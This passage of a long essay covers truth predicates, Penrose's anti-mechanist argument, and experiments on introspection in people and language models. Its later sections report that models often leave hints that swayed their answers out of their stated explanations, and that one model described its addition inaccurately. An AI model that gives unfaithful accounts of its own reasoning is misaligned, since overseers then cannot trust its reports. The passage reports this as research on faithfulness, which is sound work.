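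The hierarchy of languages is also hard to describe in any of its own languages. The sentence "Every language in the hierarchy has a truth predicate in the next one" is about all the levels at once, so it doesn't belong to any of them.

### Truth for sentences of limited complexity

Artemov's proof about consistency used partial truth predicates, which PA can define for itself. They cover sentences up to a fixed complexity, measured by how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate:

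- **Level 0.** We can check a sentence such as 5 + 7 = 2 × 6 by calculation. The formula Tr₀(x) means that the calculation for the sentence with code x gives the answer "true".
- **Level 1.** Take a sentence of the form "there is an x such that B(x)", where calculation can check B for each number. Tr₁ holds of it if there is a number n such that Tr₀ holds of B(n). Sentences that begin with "for all" work similarly.
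- **Level 2.** Tr₂ holds of "for every x there is a y such that B(x, y)" if, for every number n, Tr₁ holds of "there is a y such that B(n, y)".

The definitions get longer at each level, so no finite formula covers them all. Each level also has its own liar sentence, which PA proves equivalent to the claim that Trₙ does not hold of it. This sentence must be too complex for Trₙ to cover, because otherwise there would be a contradiction. Trₙ therefore does not hold of the sentence, and since that is what the sentence claims, it is true.

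This restriction is mild in practice. The textbook definition of a limit ("for every ε there is a δ such that for every x …") has three alternating quantifiers, and people struggle to follow sentences with many more. A reasoner could therefore define truth for every sentence it was likely to use, though not for its whole language.

A system can express some claims that it cannot prove. Tarski's theorem does not stop PA from expressing the claim that all its theorems of the form "every number passes this test" are true. Feferman, who credits the observation to Hilbert, notes that a system's theorems of this form are all true exactly when the system is consistent, and Cheng adds that PA can prove this equivalence. So if PA proved the claim, it would also prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

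### Kripke's construction

In *Outline of a theory of truth*, Kripke gave up the assumption that every sentence is either true or false. This allows a language to have a single word "true" that applies to all its sentences. We start with no verdicts about what is true, and fill them in over a series of rounds by these rules:

- "X is true" gets the verdict that X had at the end of the previous round. If X had none, it stays blank.
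- "Not" swaps true and false, and leaves a blank as it is.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and blank otherwise.

Here are six sentences, including the liar sentence L:

| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 + 2 = 4 | true | true | true |
| B: A is true | – | true | true |
| C: B is not true | – | – | false |
| D: A is true or L is true | – | true | true |
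| L: L is not true | – | – | – |
| M: M is true | – | – | – |

Further rounds change nothing here. D gets a verdict even though it mentions the liar, because its first part is enough to make it true. L and M stay blank because the rules can give each a verdict only if it already has one. We could have started by counting M as true, or as false, and applying the rules would not have changed that verdict. The rules would overturn either verdict on L, so Kripke calls it *paradoxical*. Sentences like A, B, C and D, which the rounds settle without any such starting assumption, are *grounded*.

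A full language takes infinitely many rounds. One example is the claim that every sentence in this series is true: A, "A is true", "'A is true' is true", and so on. That claim gets its verdict only after all the finite rounds. The rounds can continue through the ordinals, as in Lucas's contest. According to Speranski's *On Kripke's theory of truth*, they stop changing any verdicts by the first ordinal that no machine can name, if not before. From then on, "X is true" always has the same verdict as X. This does not contradict Tarski's theorem, which assumes ordinary logic with no blanks.

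In Kripke's language, "L is true or L is not true" stays blank, so we can no longer assume "A or not A" for every sentence, and many ordinary proofs rely on that assumption. The language also can't express the fact that the liar sentence is not true. L ends up blank, so it is not true, but the sentence "L is not true" is L itself, which is blank. To state this fact, we need a metalanguage again, as Kripke acknowledged.

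Solomon Feferman turned Kripke's idea into a formal system, called KF, that keeps ordinary logic. But in the version that adds "if A is true, then A", we can prove that L is not true, and from this we can prove L itself, so the system has a theorem that is provably not true.

### Truth as a matter of degree

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz replaced truth with probability. They considered a system that gives a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about those probabilities. If the probability of A is strictly between a and b, the system must give probability 1 to the claim that A's probability is in that range. They proved that for any consistent set of starting axioms, some coherent assignment of probabilities meets this condition.

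To see what happens to the liar, let V be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of V is below 50%".

1. Suppose V's probability is below 50%. Then the system is certain that it is below 50%, so it is certain of V, and V's probability is 100%. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose it is above 50%. Then the system is certain that it is above 50%, so it is certain that V is false, and V's probability is 0. This is a contradiction too.
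3. So the probability is exactly 50%.

The system cannot be certain of this exact figure, because it would then be certain that V is false. But it is certain that the figure lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, and within any narrower range around the exact value. It can therefore represent its own probabilities to any degree of precision, but not exactly.

This is a small loss. A larger one is that no program can compute these probabilities if the axioms include those of PA. Provable sentences get 100% and refutable ones get 0%, so a program that estimated the probabilities could always separate the two groups, which is known to be impossible for PA. Logical inductors can be computed because their probabilities become coherent only in the long run.

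### The knower paradox

Replacing truth with knowledge leads to a similar contradiction, even though a knowledge predicate, unlike a truth predicate, doesn't have to hold of every true sentence. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed this in 1960 while studying the puzzle of the surprise examination.

Let K(x) mean that a certain person knows the sentence with code x. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N that is equivalent to ¬K(⌜N⌝), or "this person does not know N". We make three assumptions:

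- (a) If the person knows N, then N is true.
- (b) The person knows (a).
- (c) The person knows whatever follows from (a) and arithmetic, if they know (a).

The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the person knows N. By (a), N is true, so the person does not know N. This is a contradiction, so the person does not know N.
2. N is equivalent to what we have just shown, so N is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 used only (a) and arithmetic, so N follows from them.
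4. By (b) and (c), the person knows N, which contradicts step 1.

The knower paradox is an exact form of the contradiction that worried Benacerraf. The liar argument uses both directions of Tarski's equivalence, from A to "A is true" and back. The knower paradox uses only the step from "A is known" to A, together with the assumption that someone knows this step is valid. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern gives a closely related version, due to John Myhill and Montague, that derives a contradiction from the principles that whatever is known is true and that whatever we can prove is known.

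The remedies for knowledge have similar drawbacks to the remedies for truth. In epistemic arithmetic we can't construct N, but we also can't express general claims such as "everything the mind knows is true". We could also divide knowledge into levels, as Tarski did with truth. Penrose's second argument against mechanism requires a notion of knowledge without either restriction.

### Penrose's second argument

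Putnam objected that Lucas could assert a machine's Gödel sentence only if he knew that the machine was consistent. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose added an argument meant to avoid this requirement. Most reviewers missed it, and Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to his critics. In this argument, "I am F" means that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans in principle.

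1. Suppose I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. The axiom is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
3. F′ is therefore consistent. So its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
5. If I am F, then F can prove whatever I can show, including the statement in step 4.
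6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can combine this with the statement in step 4 to prove G(F′). This contradicts step 3.
7. So I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

The consistency of F follows from the supposition, so nobody has to examine F to establish it. In his reply to Putnam, Lucas relied on a guarantee of consistency that the machine did not have. The argument also addresses this weakness, because F′ has the same extra information as the person.

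*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers 1995) calls this argument more interesting than Penrose's first and reports no obvious flaw in it. Chalmers read it as showing that a person cannot *know* that they are F. Penrose replied that it shows more, because it only requires supposing that they are F.

### Why the premises are inconsistent

The argument requires "true" and "can prove" to apply to sentences that contain those words. Step 2 treats "I am F" as true, and this sentence is about what I can prove. Step 5 assumes that I can prove step 4, which is also about what I can prove. If I can prove that everything I prove is true, then "true" applies to a sentence containing "true".

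Step 2 relies on the principle that whatever I can prove is true, and step 5 on the principle that anything I have shown is something I can prove. Together, these principles lead to a contradiction in Myhill and Montague's version of the knower paradox. Penrose's premises are therefore inconsistent whether or not I am F, so the contradiction in step 6 is no reason to reject the supposition. Stern credits this point to Chalmers and Stewart Shapiro, among others.

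Chalmers, building on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, rejected the premise that we can be unassailably certain of our own soundness, though he holds that we may well be sound. The proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem uses only the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions, so it also works if □A means "I am unassailably certain of A", provided this certainty meets the same conditions. Any such reasoner who is certain of its own consistency is therefore inconsistent, whether or not a machine could imitate it.

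Penrose thought it absurd to say that mathematicians cannot trust their own methods of proof. He answered that the contradiction in Chalmers's proof arises only if a reasoner makes claims about every kind of sentence, and he limited the argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. An oracle that asserts all the true statements of this kind and nothing else can believe that everything it asserts is true, because it never has to assert the self-referential sentence in Chalmers's proof, which is of a different kind.

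The example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust itself, but it does not repair the argument. In step 5, F has to prove "If I am F, then G(F′)". The restriction excludes this sentence because, although G(F′) is about a computation that never stops, "I am F" is about what people can prove. Stern raises the same difficulty for any attempt to limit the argument to sentences of arithmetic.

Stern also tries rewriting the argument with an explicit truth predicate. Step 2 then needs three principles: if A, then A is true; whatever follows from truths is true; and no false sentence of arithmetic is true. These principles are inconsistent on their own. If the liar sentence L were not true, then L would hold, so by the first principle it would be true. So L is true, which means that ¬L holds, and by the first principle ¬L is true as well. L and ¬L together imply 0 = 1, so by the second principle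 0 = 1 is true, which contradicts the third. Limiting the first principle to sentences without the word "true" doesn't help, because a sentence like N then produces another contradiction.

Penrose gave more weight to the simpler Gödelian argument than to this one, which he did not regard as his real reason for rejecting mechanism. Putnam's objection applies to the simpler argument.

### What Koellner proved

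Although the argument's premises are inconsistent, a consistent theory of truth might still support some version of it. Koellner tested this with DTK, an extension of a theory that Feferman published in 2008. In Feferman's theory, some sentences are *determinate* and others, such as the liar, are not. "A is true" is equivalent to A only if A is determinate. All sentences of arithmetic are determinate. DTK adds a predicate K for what the idealized mind can prove. From a proof of A we may infer that the mind can prove A, but only if we can also prove that A is determinate.

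This blocks Penrose's argument at steps 2 and 5. "I am F" compares what F and the mind can prove in the whole language, including indeterminate sentences, and is itself indeterminate. So we cannot treat it as true in step 2 merely because we have supposed it. Step 5 fails for a similar reason.

According to Cheng, Koellner showed that DTK is consistent and proves Gödel's disjunction, but settles neither half when both are about arithmetic. Koellner suggests that the halves may themselves be absolutely undecidable, unless they are too unclear to have an answer.

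Corradini and Galvan (2024) point out in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* that DTK does prove that no machine matches the mind if we compare them over the whole language of DTK instead of only arithmetic. However, this theorem is indeterminate, so we cannot use DTK to conclude that it is true. They then prove a determinate version, on which the mind and any given machine must differ somewhere, though the difference may be that the machine proves arithmetical sentences that the mind cannot.

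Corradini and Galvan also claim that if a machine did this, the mind could not know that the machine was consistent. Their proof wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only true sentences of arithmetic. PA*, which is PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), is a counterexample. The mind cannot know ¬Con(PA), because it is false, but anyone who knows that PA is consistent can also know that PA* is consistent. Their claim is correct if we replace "consistent" with "sound".

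A different theory of truth can give a different verdict. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, uses KF, the formal version of Kripke's theory, to derive the conclusion that Penrose wanted:

1. Suppose the mind can prove exactly the theorems of some formal system F, which uses ordinary logic.
2. F proves "L or not L", where L is the liar sentence, because ordinary logic proves it.
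3. Whatever the mind can prove is true, so "L or not L" is true.
4. In KF, "A or B" is true only if A is true or B is true. So L is true or ¬L is true.
5. Both cases lead to a contradiction, because in this theory whatever is true holds. If L is true, then L holds, so L is not true. If ¬L is true, then ¬L holds, so L is true after all, and we are back in the first case.

This argument is valid in KF, but it has little to do with machines, because the only fact it uses about F is that F proves "L or not L". The same reasoning would show that the mind cannot match any collection of sentences that includes "L or not L", even one that no machine could list. Stern does not find the argument convincing either. KF proves sentences that are not true by its own standards, and it cannot show that the argument's conclusion is true.

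Koellner admits that nobody can survey every possible theory of truth, and logicians keep producing new ones. In *On Classical Determinate Truth*, Castaldo and Nicolai (2025) propose theories that use ordinary logic both for proofs and for what counts as true. Stern's argument relies on a gap between the two in KF, where "L or not L" is provable but not true, and the new theories remove that gap. Gödel expected a solution to the paradoxes to yield a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. The solutions logicians have tested so far yield either no such proof or one that depends on an odd feature of the solution.

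### Does understanding require a definition of truth?

Some people conclude from Tarski's theorem that a machine cannot understand what its symbols mean. The best form of the argument starts from the plausible idea that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true. The philosopher Donald Davidson made truth central to the theory of meaning in this way. A computer follows rules about the shapes of symbols, and by Tarski's theorem, no formula in a system's own language can define which of its sentences are true. The argument concludes that a computer's symbols must get their meaning from the people who interpret them, whereas people grasp the meaning of their own words. Penrose held a related view. Feferman reports that Penrose used Tarski's theorem to argue that no formal system can "properly encapsulate" truth, and both men agreed that mathematics depends on what its symbols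 mean.

Putnam gave another version in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He had criticized Lucas's use of Gödel, but here he used a similar method against the hope of formalizing human reason. He argued that interpreting what people mean can require everything we know and all our judgement about what is reasonable, so a complete formal account of meaning would also need a formal account of reason.

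Suppose a program J is meant to list every statement it is reasonable to believe. The diagonal lemma gives a statement U equivalent to "J does not list U". If J lists U, anyone can run J and see that U is false, so it was not reasonable to believe U. If we are justified in thinking that J is right, we can therefore conclude that J does not list U. But this gives us a good reason to believe U, so J should have listed it. Putnam concluded that our reasoning can go beyond any formal account we can give of it.

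This argument has the same form as the knower paradox, and a similar limit. It shows that we could not be justified in accepting J as a complete account of our own reason, but it does not rule out that such a program exists, as Benacerraf's reply to Lucas makes clear. A machine that reasoned about its own standards would face the same difficulty, so the argument does not distinguish people from machines. It also leaves open whether a reasoner that cannot formalize its own standards understands what it says.

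The argument from Tarski's theorem fails because using a language does not require a definition of truth for it. Children use the word "true" correctly long before they can define it, and no adult has a definition of truth for all of English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) opens with a liar sentence, "The first sentence in this essay is a lie", which readers understand well enough to see the problem. If understanding a language required defining truth for it, either nobody would understand English or English speakers would have done what Tarski's theorem rules out for formal languages.

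One could reasonably reply that people grasp truth implicitly, even without a definition, but the reply needs an account of what that grasp consists of. Horwich (1998) argues in *Truth* that truth has no hidden nature. On his view, words get their meaning from how people use them, and understanding "true" is mostly a matter of accepting statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". A machine can also use "true" in this way. We can add the word to PA as a new, undefined symbol, along with Tarski's equivalence for every sentence of arithmetic, and a machine can list all the resulting theorems. It can do the same for a theory like KF, in which "true" applies to sentences that contain the word itself, with the drawbacks already described.

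A definition of truth is also not enough for understanding. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, so a program that checks proofs in set theory can check proofs about that definition, but few people would say the program therefore understands numbers. People who deny that machines understand language may have better reasons, such as that a machine has never seen snow. But that objection is about the machine's connection to the world, which defining truth in a richer language would not provide.

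## What people and language models can report about their own workings

The theorems limit what a system can prove, define or compute about itself. To learn how much people and language models know about their own workings in practice, researchers have to run experiments. They have found a good deal of ignorance, often accompanied by a fluent explanation, but also some real self-knowledge. The failures they have measured do not resemble the ones the theorems describe.

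Introspection means forming beliefs about one's own states from those states, rather than from outside evidence or general knowledge. To test it, researchers need an independent way to find the right answer. Many create the state themselves by arranging goods on a table, swapping a photograph or changing the numbers inside a neural network.

### Choosing between identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position, and when they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

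Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorize pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it.

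People also reported influences that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from a novel, but some read a version without its description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who were shown the description only afterwards predicted almost the same effect. The first group were probably guessing too, since reading the description as part of the scene did not help them judge its effect.

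Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with general theories about what influences people. Such explanations are right only when the true cause is obvious.

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also compared groups, so they can't show which individuals were wrong. If the word pairs raised the frequency of "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and those who said they thought of Tide because their mothers used it may have been right.

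*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A shopper might be aware of comparing two pairs and finding one smoother without knowing that its position made it seem smoother. The distinction is fair and narrows what the study shows. But the interviewers did ask about causes, and the shoppers ruled out position when they could have said they didn't know.

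### Choice blindness

In a later experiment, individuals explained choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps that participants said in a later interview they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%.

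They explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some cited features their original choice lacked, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others cited features only the original had, such as a smile when they were now holding a picture of a solemn face.

Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports similar results for jam and tea. People noticed at most a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

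So a person can give a specific and apparently sincere reason that played no part in the choice. However, people may miss the swap partly because they have forgotten which face they chose, and they then have to work out their reasons from the one in front of them. The experiment also does not show whether people's explanations of their real choices are accurate.

### Where people report accurately

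Some self-reports are much better. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. The homes varied on nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from their choices.

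In two studies of homes, the correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a study of films, it averaged 0.57. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes before telling them the results, and the scientists' average guess was 0.44.

Participants might have inferred the weights from memories of their choices, as an outsider who saw those choices could. To check this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that observer for accurate estimates of the weights. For homes, the participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the actual weights as the observers' estimates did, and for films, five times as much. The participants apparently had information that the observers lacked.

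People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had looked only at the most important one. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing.

These results are compatible with those of Nisbett and Wilson. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and later gave them a list of the features. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People may know the considerations they deliberately weigh and still miss influences they have never thought about, such as the position of an object on a table.

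People may be able to learn to notice some of those influences. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* describes a way to test this. People tend to like pictures more when they have seen them before, but they rarely mention this as a reason. If they began to report the influence of familiarity after practising attending to their own thoughts, their earlier ignorance would have come from where they directed their attention.

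### Injecting concepts into a language model

Researchers can test a language model more directly, because they can record and change its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes. The main test works as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about dogs", and record its activations in one layer of the network.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a pattern that represents "dog".
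3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network. Add the pattern to its activations while it answers, and ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
4. On other trials, add nothing, to see how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

In the newest study, *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (November 2026) tested six models that handle both text and images. Google's Gemma-3-27B detected and named the injected concept in 35% of trials, and reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. Injection can make a model more likely to say the concept's word, but this does not seem to explain the 35%, because Gemma named the concept only 3% of the time when the researchers injected the same patterns and asked for the first word that came to mind. None of the other five models reliably identified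 the concepts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections but named fewer than 5% of the concepts.

Gemma's success rate was 35% with a blank grey image but only 3% with an image of an unrelated object. When the injection was stronger, Gemma often reported the concept as something in the picture. With different instructions, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures when nothing had been injected, and named something associated with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

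Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised the test and released the first results in 2025. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, with no false alarms in 100 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells the model that half of the trials are controls.

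Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that point, the model answered that it had meant to say the word. So the answer depended on the model's earlier activations, and Lindsey could make it false by changing them.

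### Do these reports amount to introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a correct report in the original test could mean either "someone has changed my activations" or "something is unusual", because both are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had done well on the original test, but they often reported an injected thought on the new trials too. Even when the researchers let them answer that the manipulation was in the text, the models could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. Gemma-3-27B also failed this version.

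A simple alarm could pass the original test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be accurate without representing anything about the system's thoughts. Gemma's result requires more, because the rule could not name the concept, but an alarm combined with a tendency to say a certain word might be enough. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it. Singh and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated introspection in this strong sense, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

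A model's activations can also contain information that its answers leave out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually answered no when asked whether a concept had been injected, although its activations contained a clear signal of the injection that weakened in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the increase was not just a greater tendency to answer yes.

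Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured this gap at different stages of training. They gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations for one of them, and asked which one. Guessing gives 11%. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the answer in the model's activations:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
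|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was in the network early in training, but the model learned to report it only later. The probe reached 37% even before training, when the network's weights were random. Such a disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so the model's eventual success doesn't imply that it can report on the rest of its processing. The model scored only 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer.

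### Explaining a calculation or an answer

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

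The model probably learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and learned to explain addition from text people wrote about how they add. Ordinary training does little to make the explanation match the calculation. This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found, since the model described how people usually add.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when the hint is included, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. This test has an advantage over the stockings study because researchers can give the same model the same choice twice without it remembering the first time.

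In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint designed by Chen and colleagues (2025). When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young reports that Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

According to a keyword count by Young, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in their reasoning but in only 28.6% in their answers. The models often wrote in their reasoning that a hint mattered, then left this out of the answer. The rates depend on how researchers classify the text. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

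A model can use written reasoning to work out an answer, not only to explain one afterward. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But it also mentions evidence that models sometimes keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

### Habits, grammar and other self-knowledge

Models can describe some habits they acquired in training. In a 2025 study cited in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions. The models could describe these tendencies when asked, although the training examples contained no descriptions of them.

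Plunkett and colleagues (2025, discussed by Singh and colleagues) got a result much like the one with people choosing homes. They trained models to make choices using random weights for different features, and the models then reported the weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge. But the models might have been reporting facts about themselves stored during training, instead of observing themselves as they chose.

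In other cases, a model seems to know no more about itself than an outsider does. A language model gives a probability to every sentence, so researchers can check whether "The keys are here" gets a higher probability than "The keys is here" without asking the model. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared these probabilities with models' answers about which sentences were grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The answers may well have been correct about English, but they gave no sign of *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack.

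A language model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But later work by Song and colleagues, described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), indicates that the model inferred its temperature from features of the sentence that any reader could use.

Binder and colleagues found better evidence of privileged access. They trained models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted itself better than another model did with the same information about it. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by running the calculation that produces the behaviour, without representing any facts about that calculation.

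### Three causes of failure

A *logical limit* applies even to a system without faults, but only to questions that refer to the system's own answers. For example, both "yes" and "no" are wrong answers to "Is the answer you are about to give 'no'?"

A *size limit*, as in the ten-switch example, arises because a self-model is smaller than the system that contains it and has to leave things out. For each token, OLMo 3 32B computes 5,120 numbers in each of 64 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is more than five million bits, too many for a short reply to convey. But a reply needs only about three bits to identify the right sentence out of nine.

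A *contingent fault* is one that different training, upbringing or evolution could have prevented. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn attribute people's failures of self-knowledge to their motives, such as the wish to avoid unwelcome thoughts, and to the architecture of the mind, which keeps much of perception and motor learning out of consciousness. The motives are contingent, but the architecture may be partly due to the brain's limited size, since a brain that recorded all its processes would need room for the records.

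None of these experiments asked a question of the kind that a logical limit requires. If a shopper had said, "I chose this pair because it was on the right", saying so would not have made it false. Nor does reporting an injected concept remove it, or mentioning a hint undo its effect. A correct answer was possible in every case, and the failures must have other causes:

| Failure | Likeliest cause | Reason |
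|---|---|---|
| Shoppers overlooked the effect of position | contingent | The correct answer is short, but it did not fit their ideas about why people choose stockings. |
| People defended a face they had rejected | size and contingent | They could not remember every face in detail, but they could have said that they were unsure. |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its addition | contingent | A sentence or two is enough to describe the method it used. |
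| Models did not mention hints | contingent | Young found that the training method and model family predicted the rate better than the number of parameters did. |
| Models missed injected concepts | mostly contingent | A change of prompt greatly increased detection in the Qwen model. |
| OLMo 3 could not find the disturbed sentence | contingent | The same network learned to do it with more training. |
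| Models' answers about grammar showed no privileged access | probably contingent | The probabilities are in the network, but it is not clear that training would teach a model to report them. |

Gemma's difficulty with pictures is harder to classify. Its success may have fallen from 35% to 3% because the picture and the injected concept competed for limited room, which would be a size limit. Lack of room is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because when the researchers injected the concepts at a slightly earlier layer, Gemma still detected 45% of them with a picture present and correctly reported both the picture and the concept in 9% of trials.

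The limited size of a self-model explains why people lack knowledge of their own workings better than it explains why they invent reasons. Nisbett and Wilson note that people asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name usually answer, "I don't know, it just came to me." That answer accurately reflects a self-model that leaves out how memory works. The shoppers' self-models also left something out, but the shoppers filled the gap with a plausible-sounding explanation. Language models learn from text in which people give such explanations.

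If these faults are contingent, it should be possible to reduce them. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, proposes one way to train more faithful reasoning. The model's reasoning names the facts that decided its answer. Researchers then change those facts, ask again, and reward the model if its answer changes as the reasoning implies. Success would be strong evidence that the faults were contingent, but failure would be weaker evidence that they weren't, because the training method might be a poor one.

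### What would be evidence of a logical limit

Poor results alone would not prove a logical limit, even if they lasted for decades. An outsider doing better than the system itself would not prove one either. The probe did far better than OLMo 3 early in training, but more training almost closed the gap.

A better test would compare two questions about the same network, set up so that it always gives the same reply to the same text:

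- **About itself.** "Will your reply to this message be 'no'?"
- **About a copy.** "An identical copy of you has received the message 'Will your reply to this message be "no"?' Was its reply 'no'?"

If the network has to answer "yes" or "no", it will always get the first question wrong, whatever its size and training. It can get the second right, because its answer doesn't affect the copy. A difference between the two scores would therefore come from the first question referring to its own answer, not from ignorance about the network.

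We don't need to run this experiment, since logic already guarantees the error on the first question. It would be more interesting to find the same pattern in a question that people have some other reason to ask. Suppose someone always fails to predict whether they will accept an invitation. To attribute this to a logical limit, researchers would have to show that making the prediction leads the person to do the opposite. The errors should persist however much the person learns about their own habits, but become avoidable when the prediction no longer affects the decision, for example because the person writes it down and forgets it. If the errors continued even then, the person would be bad at predicting their own behavior.

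Perfect accuracy in all these experiments would not be evidence against the theorems either. A person might always know why they chose a pair of stockings and still be a machine that, as Benacerraf argued, cannot prove which machine it is.
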